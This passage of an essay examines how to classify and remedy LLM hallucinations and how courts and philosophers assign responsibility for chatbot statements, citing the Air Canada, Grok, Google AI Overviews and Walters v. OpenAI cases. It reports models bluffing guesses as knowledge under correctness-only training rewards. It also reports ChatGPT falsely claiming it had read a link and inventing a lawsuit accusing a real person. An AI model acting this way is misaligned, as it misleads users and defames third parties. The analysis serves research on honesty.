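The team also surveyed a small sample of 24 first authors of such papers. All but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it, as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations.

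The proposed scheme starts with a question that a model has answered wrongly. Researchers vary the question's phrasing, the instructions and the sampling settings without adding any hints, and then give the question one of three labels:

- It is a semantic illusion if at least one variation produces the right answer.
- It is expressed uncertainty if no reply is right but at least one admits doubt or abstains.
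- It is a confabulation if every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's.

The researchers labelled questions from two trivia tests for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used up to 30 paraphrases, three instructions that asked only for an answer, and five sampling settings. A second version added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With ten variants, the wrong answers divided as follows.

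| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Adding one instruction removed most of the confabulations. This fits the guessing account well, because it suggests that the models could often have signalled doubt but had not been asked to. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a single "I don't know" among many replies is enough to change the label.

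### What the labels can and can't show

The labels depend on which prompts researchers try. Trying more prompts can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because a right answer still counts if the model later fails. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of facts that the model can't produce under any prompt. Extra paraphrases reclassified roughly a fifth of the confabulations, and the labels became fairly stable at about ten paraphrases. Kim and colleagues recommend using that many, with little or no randomness in the sampling.

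A problem they say less about is luck. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five settings make 450 replies. If a model picked a birthday at random each time, it would name the right one at least once with a probability of

1 − (364/365)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 71%

Complete ignorance would then usually count as a semantic illusion. With ten replies the figure is about 3%, which is another reason to prefer the shorter procedure. Luck can't explain most of the actual results, because for a typical semantic illusion Gemma answered 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Luck could matter for questions with few plausible answers.

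The researchers then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. This table covers those that rely on uncertainty estimates. The second and fourth rows use the labels that included the invitation to say "I don't know".

| Average result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
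| Corrected, of those detected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, with invitation | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The detectors caught admitted uncertainty most often, though it is the least misleading kind of wrong reply. A detector can therefore score well largely by flagging replies that already include "I don't know". The methods varied so much that the differences in detection are uncertain, but the difference in correction is clear.

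The best method also depended on the label. Methods that read doubt from the model's wording were best at detecting expressed uncertainty, and those that compared several replies were best at correcting semantic illusions. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used activations did best on confabulations. Only methods that used outside knowledge corrected confabulations at a substantial rate, about 20%.

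It would be circular to define semantic illusions as errors that rephrasing can fix and then find that rephrasing fixes them. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appeared for methods that never rephrase anything. This answers the charge of strict circularity, but the label still selects questions the model already answers correctly some of the time. Almost any disturbance is more likely to produce the right answer on these questions than on others. The results therefore show that the label is useful for choosing a remedy, but they are weaker evidence of what causes the error.

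### Two technical meanings of confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues also use the word "confabulation", but for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to pick tokens. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception.

An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows how far apart the two definitions are. A model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues class the wrong answer as a confabulation because it is arbitrary, while under Kim and colleagues' definition it is a semantic illusion because the model is able to give the right answer.

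| What the model does | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between the right and a wrong answer to the same wording | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Gives varying wrong dates under every phrasing, without doubt | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives the same wrong date under every phrasing, without doubt | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Repeats a wrong date under one phrasing, gives the right one under another | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
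| Gives varying wrong dates and sometimes says "I don't know" | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

DeepSeek-V3's replies belong in the second row if further phrasings would also have failed without any sign of doubt. The second row is the only one where both teams would use the word. Wang and colleagues' broad sense, any fluent and plausible falsehood, would cover the wrong answers in all five rows, while Marín's would cover none of them, since Marín classes such answers as factual errors "within frame", like naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

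Each team links its definition to a lack of knowledge, but they interpret the Sotorasib case in opposite ways. Varying answers could come from a model that is guessing between two familiar names or from one that has stored the fact but retrieves it unreliably, and neither definition distinguishes these cases.

### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could usually supply it when given the original text that preceded it. It counted as knowing the fact only if it usually answered four ordinary questions about it correctly, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. A model might correctly answer that Oasis played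 their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. A fact's rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the others.

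These results limit how far gaps in the training data can explain invented facts. They don't refute that explanation for birthdays, because a fact stated in a Wikipedia article is far easier to learn than a date that appears on one web page or none. The storage test can also overstate what a model has stored, because a passage of about 100 words can narrow down the answer.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with the large number of semantic illusions, because they compared overall performance under two styles of phrasing. If one style corrects some answers and spoils as many others, the average stays the same. Kim and colleagues asked whether any of many variations would produce a correct answer to a particular question. Together, the findings make rephrasing a poor remedy for an ordinary user, because when one paraphrase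 in six or seven works, someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which one it was.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a smaller hint, only the first token of the correct answer, and let them continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token, whereas a random first token lowered accuracy. The method can diagnose errors but can't remedy them, because researchers need to know the answer to give the hint. It would also prove little about a birthday. If the first token reveals the day of the month, a guessing model has at most 12 dates left.

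### Matching the remedy to the fault

Together, these tests suggest the following matches.

| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | No phrasing or reasoning helps | Retrieval from a reliable source | The search may fail |
| Fact applied inconsistently | Some attempts succeed | Rephrasing, resampling or reasoning | Wrong answers can agree |
| Guessing | The model abstains selectively when allowed to | Scoring that rewards abstention | The model may abstain too much |
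| Output contradicts what the model represents | It gives another answer without the incentive | Honesty training | Hidden beliefs are hard to identify |

Retrieval is the obvious remedy for Kalai's birthday if some source lists it. The 20% correction rate for confabulations is weak evidence of how well retrieval would work, because that group contained only three methods, one of which edits facts stored in a model. Retrieval also leaves open what a model should do when it finds nothing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses this for models that search before answering. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and about 1 − p for abstaining, where p is the model's estimated chance of being right, with an adjustment during training to prevent too much or too little abstention. At p = 0.3, the reward is about 0.7 for abstaining and averages 0.3 for answering, so the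 model should abstain, whereas at p = 0.8 it should answer.

Resampling works when the right answer is the most common one. In Althoubi's maths tests, taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors made with a single answer. None of 280 attempts to improve on this by weighting answers by confidence succeeded after statistical correction. For the ten made-up birthdays above, a vote would choose 3 July.

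### Rewarding abstention

Training experiments now provide some of the causal evidence the guessing account lacked. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two ways of scoring answers during reinforcement learning. When the score depended only on whether the answer was right, the model quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely. It kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions when a right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This shows that rewarding only correctness can produce guessing, though not that it did so in DeepSeek-V3. *TIAR* (2026), citing Wei and colleagues, attributes a 19.1% cut in hallucination rates to three-way scoring.

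*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full marks for either answering correctly or admitting uncertainty. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of facts about people and things, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a test of difficult science. A model could earn full marks under this rule by never answering, but according to the paper, Qwen3-8B kept the answers it was confident about because that was the easiest way to raise its score without changing much else.

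Other models do get stuck abstaining. Many training methods sample several replies to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose that early in training three replies are wrong and score −1, while one abstains and scores 0. The average is −0.75, so the method reinforces the abstention. Once all four replies abstain, they all score 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* (2026) reports that this can make a model abstain permanently before it has found answers it could have given.

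*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Penalising wrong answers makes selective abstention the best policy, but training may not reach it.

### Answers that contradict an internal signal

Honesty training would reward a model for saying what it represents as true. It can't supply a birthday that the model never learned, so when a fact is missing, the honest answer is "I don't know", which abstention rewards also encourage. Honesty training does something different only when a model represents one answer as true and gives another.

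The best evidence that this distinction matters for the remedy comes from steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs. Simhi and colleagues found in *HACK* that steering removed up to 22% of errors when the model had shown that it knew the answer, and less than 8% when it hadn't. They didn't test training, and their results don't show that the errors were lies. MASK comes closer to testing for lies. Developers who want to train against lies would need a way to recognise them, and Cooney and colleagues found that current detectors are unreliable.

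### Which descriptions are worth keeping

For the birthday, "error" is the best starting point, as long as it means a guess made without enough information. This description predicts that the dates will vary, and it fits the way GPT-5-mini abstains on some questions but not others. It fits less well when the models Calderon and colleagues studied had stored a fact but couldn't recall it. "Semantic illusion" or "recall failure" is more informative in those cases.

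The distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations is worth keeping because it helps researchers decide whether to look for a better prompt or a better source. But the word "confabulation" has acquired so many meanings that a description of the test result, such as "wrong under all ten phrasings, with no doubt expressed", would be clearer.

"Lie" is useful when removing an incentive brings back the answer the model consistently gives elsewhere. "Bullshit" fits best when information has little influence on the reply. For instance, more facts would probably not have helped Llama-3-8b much in the Marketplace experiment, because its training rewarded it for pleasing customers.

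If DeepSeek-V3 lacked the date, its answer about the birthday had two faults that need separate descriptions. The date was wrong, which is an "error" that retrieval might correct. The answer also presented a guess as knowledge. "Bullshit" can describe this second fault if the word means only that the answer's confidence didn't depend on having the information. The remedy for it is training the model to abstain more often when it would otherwise guess.

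## Whose statement it is: the model, the company or no one

Retrieval and better training don't help a user who has already written "3 July" in her calendar. If she sends Kalai a card on the wrong day and wants someone to answer for the mistake, she could blame the model, the company that runs it, or nobody. Butlin and Viebahn think the model is a poor candidate for blame, because losing credibility isn't bad for it. They and several other philosophers look for responsibility among the people behind the model instead.

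### Speaking through someone else

Suppose a carmaker's press officer reads out the statement "We have found no fault in the brakes." She has never seen the test results and may doubt the statement. If the brakes turn out to be faulty, journalists will go to the carmaker, which has to defend the claim or withdraw it. The company is committed to the claim even though the press officer spoke the words. This is proxy assertion, in which one party asserts something through another.

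In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel proposed that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody, and called it absurd to hold a computer to a promise. Green and Michel later argued that text-generating systems perform proxy speech acts for the engineers who designed them. On this view, "03-07" could be an assertion after all, but one made by the company DeepSeek rather than by its model, DeepSeek-V3.

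The proposal to attribute a chatbot's statements to the company works well for transactions. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, rejects it as a general account but accepts that someone who orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa is dealing with Amazon. If socks arrive instead, Amazon owes the customer an apology, because Alexa only mediates, as a lawyer does for a client.

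It is less clear whom a chatbot speaks for when several companies are involved. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model for a chatbot on their own website. Green and Michel's wording suggests that the chatbot speaks for the model's engineers, but a visitor to a clinic's website would naturally take its answers as the clinic's. The comparison with people supports the visitor's reading, since a press officer speaks for whoever appointed her to speak, not for the college that trained her.

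### What the company did not do

The carmaker wrote, or at least approved, the sentence about the brakes, whereas nobody at DeepSeek chose "03-07", believed it or could have predicted it.

The lack of choice matters least, because companies often answer for sentences they didn't choose. When a shop assistant tells a customer that a washing machine will fit under the counter, the customer will expect the shop to take the machine back if it doesn't fit, even though head office never approved the claim. The shop authorised claims of that kind by employing someone to answer questions. The comparison is imperfect because the assistant also makes an assertion of her own, and the shop's commitment builds on hers. If a chatbot can't assert anything, the company's commitment has to come entirely from offering the chatbot as a source of answers.

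DeepSeek could not have predicted the particular date, but it could easily have foreseen that its model would invent some birthdays, just as an insurer knows that some houses will burn down without knowing which.

Belief is a bigger problem for theories like Grice's. No one at DeepSeek intended the user to believe that Kalai's birthday is 3 July, so the company fails Grice's test as clearly as the model does. Commitment theories have less trouble here, because a company can commit itself to a claim that none of its staff has considered, as when its software prints a delivery date on a receipt. Even if DeepSeek did assert the date in this way, it didn't lie on the traditional definition, because nobody there believed the date was wrong.

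A further difficulty is that if each of the three birthday replies was DeepSeek's assertion, the company has contradicted itself twice. A carmaker whose press officers gave three dates for the same recall would have to say which was right, but DeepSeek presumably never had a view about Kalai's birthday. Defenders of proxy assertion could limit it to subjects on which a company invites people to rely on its chatbot. That would fit an airline's chatbot explaining the airline's fares much better than a general assistant guessing a stranger's birthday.

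### A commitment that no one holds

Löhr thinks cases like these leave a "speech act responsibility gap". Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, for learning machines whose behaviour nobody fully controls or can predict. One of his examples is a lift that learns from traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Critics reply that some of these cases are simply accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to blame anyone.

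According to Löhr, that reply doesn't work for speech. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The only words we have for a chatbot's replies are words such as "statement" and "promise".
2. These words normally imply that someone has taken on a commitment to the hearer.
3. The company hasn't taken on the commitment, because it neither controls nor can predict the particular reply.
4. The chatbot doesn't seem capable of taking it on.
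5. So there appears to be a commitment that no one holds.

The speaker also owes the commitment to a particular person. Anyone may condemn a drunk driver, but if a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, she is responsible to you for that being true, and you are normally the one entitled to complain if it isn't.

To support step 3, Löhr imagines a future Alexa whose manual warns that it will need about a year to learn its owner's habits. If the device wrongly says the sun is shining, he thinks blaming Amazon would be inappropriate. If it fails to turn on the oven at six, a technician may find nothing wrong with it. Amazon would become responsible if the mistakes continued after the device should have learned, but then Amazon's fault would be selling a defective product.

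He concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility so that some chatbots can bear it, or deny that chatbots speak, which would leave us without a language for what they do. He prefers the first option. The second seems less bleak than he suggests, since Mallory, with make-believe, and Williams and Bayne, with proto-assertion, have tried to supply that language.

Step 3 is also doubtful for many current chatbots, because the example depends on a device that keeps learning after its sale. DeepSeek-V3's weights didn't change between the three questions about Kalai. Its answers varied because of random sampling, which its operator can control. And most people would probably blame a weather service whose app reported sunshine during a storm, even if a manual had warned them about mistakes.

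Löhr allows that a new law could bridge a responsibility gap. So far, courts have mostly been trying to do it with old ones.

### An airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the company argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada didn't explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

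Air Canada said that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline had to take reasonable care that its information was accurate.

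The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to another page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

This ruling comes closest to filling Löhr's gap, because the company had to answer to the person its chatbot had misinformed. It is also an easy case for proxy assertion, since the chatbot was describing Air Canada's own fares. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

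### Grok and the clinic

German courts have dealt with claims that a chatbot made about other people. On 6 August 2025 the chatbot Grok, which has its own account on the social network X, answered a user with a list of German organisations described as heavily reliant on state funding. According to the list, the campaign group Campact got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

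In September, the Hamburg regional court (*Landgericht*) issued an interim injunction barring xAI, Grok's operator, from spreading the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but it submitted nothing on this point.

The court gave two short reasons why it did not matter that an AI had written the post. First, users would still take the post as a factual claim, and would even give it extra weight, because Grok describes its statements as based on facts. Second, xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on the account.

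The second reason needs more support than the court gave it. A newspaper presents readers' letters but doesn't usually assert what they say. The difference may be that a letter has another author, while readers of the Grok account have no one else to attribute the post to. Because xAI didn't defend the claim, the order is only modest evidence of what a court would decide in a contested case.

On 12 May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm held a clinic responsible for specialist titles that its chatbot had invented. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court relied on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Few clinics train their own language models, so the ruling suggests that responsibility depends on who offers the chatbot to the public, not who designed it.

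### Google's AI Overviews

The most detailed ruling concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with search results. In January 2026 someone searched for the online shop Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to subscription traps and to companies that, according to an affidavit, had no connection to it. A search six days later produced similar claims. The first source listed for them was a law firm's article that never mentioned the shop or its owner.

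The owner, a publishing house, and one of its subsidiaries complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, but a similar overview appeared eight days after their first complaint. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted an interim injunction against most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

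German law distinguishes between those who cause an infringement directly and those who contribute to someone else's. It normally treats search engines as contributors, which have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews. The court held instead that the overviews were Google's own statements, and gave these main reasons:

- The overviews used their own words and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end.
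- They made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, a point to which the court gave particular weight.
- Google introduced the AI, and only Google has influence over its algorithms.
- Google can compare an overview with its sources, whereas a search engine can't easily investigate every page it lists.
- People need search engines to find their way around the internet, but they don't need AI Overviews.
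- If Google had to act only on obvious violations, many victims would have no remedy, because they couldn't sue the linked websites over claims that those sites had never made.

This list mixes two kinds of reason. New wording and new claims are evidence that the overview was a new statement. The need to protect victims is a reason to make someone answer for the statement, whoever made it. The court found a legal version of Löhr's gap, a harmful claim no one would have to answer for, and treated the gap as a reason to hold Google responsible.

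### "Users can check"

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check an overview by following its links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is not normally free of liability just because further research could refute a statement.

The court compared users of AI Overviews to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German courts protect the subject of a false headline if the headline makes sense on its own, whatever the article adds. The overview also made sense on its own and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

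The last point is the most persuasive. Anyone who opened the law firm's article would have found nothing about Verlagshaus24, but an overview is meant to save people from opening the article. The court relied partly on the absence of a prominent warning, so it is less clear how it would have ruled if there had been one.

Google also argued that the problem had gone away, because its system had stopped producing the disputed texts and newer overviews warned users not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because the output varies and Google hadn't signed an undertaking backed by a penalty. On Marsili's account, an asserter has to defend a claim or take it back. New output from the AI didn't count as taking back the old claims, which Google had to do itself.

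The publishers didn't win on everything. One overview had linked them to a debt-collection agency, but the court thought this claim too mild to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because it found no such statement in either overview. This is puzzling, because the first overview, as reproduced in the official German text, LG München I (2026), ends with a warning about a known "scheme" that sells subscriptions in this way. Perhaps the judges thought that the warning described the scheme and not the publishers.

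### A different answer in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view of AI search summaries. A company in a perfume group had complained that the summaries named cheap imitations of its brands, and the court rejected the company's trademark and competition claims. The published judgment does not name the search operator, but the features it describes match Google's.

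| | Munich Regional Court I | LG Berlin II |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Damaging claims about publishers | Perfume trademarks in lists of imitations |
| What a user sees | A self-contained answer | A new format for search results |
| What determines the content | Algorithms that Google can influence | Information that third parties have published |
| Whose content it is | Google's own | Not the operator's own |

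The two results are compatible because the Berlin case was about trademarks. Under trademark law, the question is whether a company uses a brand name in its own commercial communication, so the Berlin court didn't have to decide whether the summaries contained false claims. But the courts disagree about how an ordinary user understands an AI summary, and each relied on its own judgement.

They disagree about control partly because they were looking at different things. Google controls the system, while the web pages it finds do much to determine what a particular summary contains. But the Berlin court went further and wrote that the result depends exclusively on which published information fits the query. That can't be right for an invented fact, because if no website connects Verlagshaus24 with a certain company, the connection must have come from somewhere else.

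The law firm Grünecker favours the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could greatly expand liability and make providers suppress too much. This worry is reasonable when the AI faithfully summarises other people's false claims, but much less convincing when the AI has added the false claim itself.

A third regional court, in Frankfurt, had already considered the issue in September 2025. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the court accepted that an incorrect AI Overview could in principle be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

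These questions are still open in Germany. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal the Munich ruling, and there seems to have been no appeal decision by early December. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the issue through the Hamm case.

### Responsibility without belief

The Munich court (LG München I) didn't find that anyone had lied, although Tech Times used the word "lie" in its full headline about Google's liability for AI Overviews. The court noted that this kind of injunction doesn't depend on fault. It also followed the Federal Constitutional Court's rule that a statement's meaning depends on how an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand it, not on the speaker's intention. The judges could therefore attribute the overviews to Google without asking whether anyone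 at the company, or the AI, believed them.

Belief came up only once, and the lack of it weakened Google's claim to free speech, although it would help a person accused of lying. The court classed the statement that the shop was "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion. German law protects even groundless opinions to some extent, but the court gave that protection less weight here because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it expressed nobody's conviction. It mattered more that the opinion also rested on false facts.

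The burden of proof also helped the publishers. The court treated the claim that they ignored letters from customers as untrue because it was damaging and Google couldn't prove it. The court didn't investigate whether the claim was true, and it didn't accept anonymous customer reviews as proof. A company will usually struggle to meet this burden for an invented fact, since the claim may have no basis.

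These rulings don't show that companies assert whatever their chatbots output. The law can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without treating the bite as something the owner did. Munich Regional Court I went further and called the overviews Google's own statements, but it was deciding whether to order Google to stop. The Canadian tribunal had to find a lack of reasonable care to award Moffatt money. Neither standard depends on what the company believed, whereas American defamation law often depends on what a publisher knew.

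The German injunctions don't fill the gap that Löhr describes either. They protect Campact and the publishers, whom the statements were about. On his account, a speaker owes the truth to the hearer, and the people who asked Google and Grok questions weren't parties to these cases.

### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a duty that would protect hearers more generally. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry mainly that a very large number of small errors, such as wrong dates, could gradually degrade what people know, even though each one hardly matters.

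"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) reviews European Union law and finds only limited duties to tell the truth, confined to particular sectors. It proposes a broader legal duty for companies that provide language models, drawing on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. It also builds on a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about Google's autocomplete. The court held Google responsible in principle for its own search suggestions, but generally required it to act only once it knew of a possible violation. Munich Regional Court I thought that Google's AI Overviews went well beyond autocomplete, because they formulate an answer to the user's question.

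"Careless" has a practical advantage over "lying" and Frankfurt's "bullshit". A court can judge carelessness from what a company did, such as how it tested a model and whether it trained the model to abstain, without deciding what the model believes or cares about. The difference in how often OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini guess would be relevant evidence of what a developer can achieve.

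The duty would be hard to define. No model is free of errors, so someone would have to decide how many are acceptable, and a strict limit could push companies towards models that decline to answer too often. Someone would also have to decide what counts as true, which is simple for birthdays but not for disputed history. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want open, democratic processes to play a part in aligning models with the truth.

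In the birthday case, Kalai could hardly argue, as the publishers did in Munich, that "3 July" damages his reputation, and the user, unlike Moffatt, hasn't lost money. Under rules like those in the Munich and Air Canada cases, probably no one would be liable for the date. A duty to avoid careless speech could still require DeepSeek to make its models guess less.

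## American defamation law: stated facts and states of mind

The Munich court could order Google to stop repeating a false claim without asking what anyone at the company believed, but American courts often have to ask. Someone who sues for defamation in the United States generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them, published it to at least one other person, and was at fault. Whether words state a fact depends on how readers would understand them. Fault depends on how careful the defendant was or what it knew, which is hard to establish when a machine wrote the words.

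How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. In Georgia, a private person has to show at least negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show actual malice, under a rule that the US Supreme Court set for public officials in New York Times v. Sullivan in 1964 and later extended to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. It doesn't require spite. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

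### Knowledge and recklessness

Making a statement one knows is false comes close to lying, but actual malice doesn't require an intention to deceive. It also matters only if the statement is false, so it wouldn't apply to Sartre's Ibbieta, who told the truth by accident.

Reckless disregard is narrower than Frankfurt's indifference to truth. Georgia's courts require a "subjective awareness of probable falsity". Someone who passes on a rumour without wondering whether it is true may be bullshitting, but she lacks that awareness. Carson's wide definition of lying is a closer match, because it covers a speaker who thinks her statement is probably false.

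| Speaker's attitude to a false claim | Traditional lie | Frankfurt's bullshit | Actual malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it is false | Yes, if she means to deceive | No | Yes |
| Thinks it is probably false | No | Only if she doesn't care | Yes |
| Has never considered whether it is true | No | Yes, if she doesn't care | Usually not |
| Believes it after a careless check | No | No | No, but she may be negligent |

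When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show that the people there responsible for the publication had this state of mind. Sullivan concerned a newspaper advertisement that people at the paper were responsible for publishing, but nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's reply before the user does.

### An invented lawsuit

Walters v. OpenAI was the first American case of its kind against an AI developer, according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). It began on 3 May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a new lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat, had just sued the attorney general of Washington state. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what happened next:

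1. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately.
2. In a new chat, he gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and couldn't read documents.
3. He entered the link again. ChatGPT now claimed to have reviewed the document, and said that it accused an unnamed treasurer of the foundation of embezzlement.
4. He asked again whether it could read the link. ChatGPT said yes and named the accused man as Mark Walters.
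5. He asked for the passage about Walters, and ChatGPT supplied one.

Walters is a radio host who had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzling from it. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, says that ChatGPT gave Riehl the full text of a complaint in Gottlieb v. Walters, a case that doesn't exist.

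Riehl found no news of the case online, and its case number belonged to an unrelated case. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who said the story was made up. When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint. He never published the accusation. The next day, he and Walters each entered the exact same prompts, but ChatGPT didn't repeat the accusation, much as DeepSeek-V3 didn't repeat its dates.

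The two sides disagree about what Riehl believed during the conversation. OpenAI quotes his testimony that he knew at once that something was wrong. Walters quotes other parts, where Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he had begun to suspect his friend. Both accounts could be true. Riehl had the real complaint, so he knew the reply was a bad summary of it, but he also testified that he had wondered whether ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit.

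### Why Walters lost

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI wasn't at fault, and Walters couldn't recover damages.

On meaning, the judge applied Georgia's test, quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), of whether readers could reasonably understand the statement "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Several facts counted against that reading. ChatGPT's replies to Riehl had included statements that it couldn't open the link and, later, that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021. Riehl knew from experience that it sometimes made things up, and OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that it could be wrong. According to the order, as quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed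 the output "without attempting to verify it". The judge added that the output conveyed no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

This reasoning combines two questions that are better kept separate: whether the output presented something as fact, and whether a sensible reader would believe it. A reader can recognise an assertion and still distrust its source. Riehl called Gottlieb because he took the output to be a factual claim that might be false. If he had read it as fiction, he would have had no reason to check it.

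On fault, the judge treated Walters as a public figure, partly because of the size of his radio audience. Walters had argued that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one, and that a defendant can't make someone a public figure by defaming them. This argument seems good, but it wouldn't have saved his case, because the judge found no evidence of negligence either.

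In Georgia, the standard for negligence in defamation depends largely on what others in the profession do. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued instead that releasing a system known to invent things was itself negligent. The judge said this would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Goldman points out that OpenAI is prominent enough to more or less set the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it.

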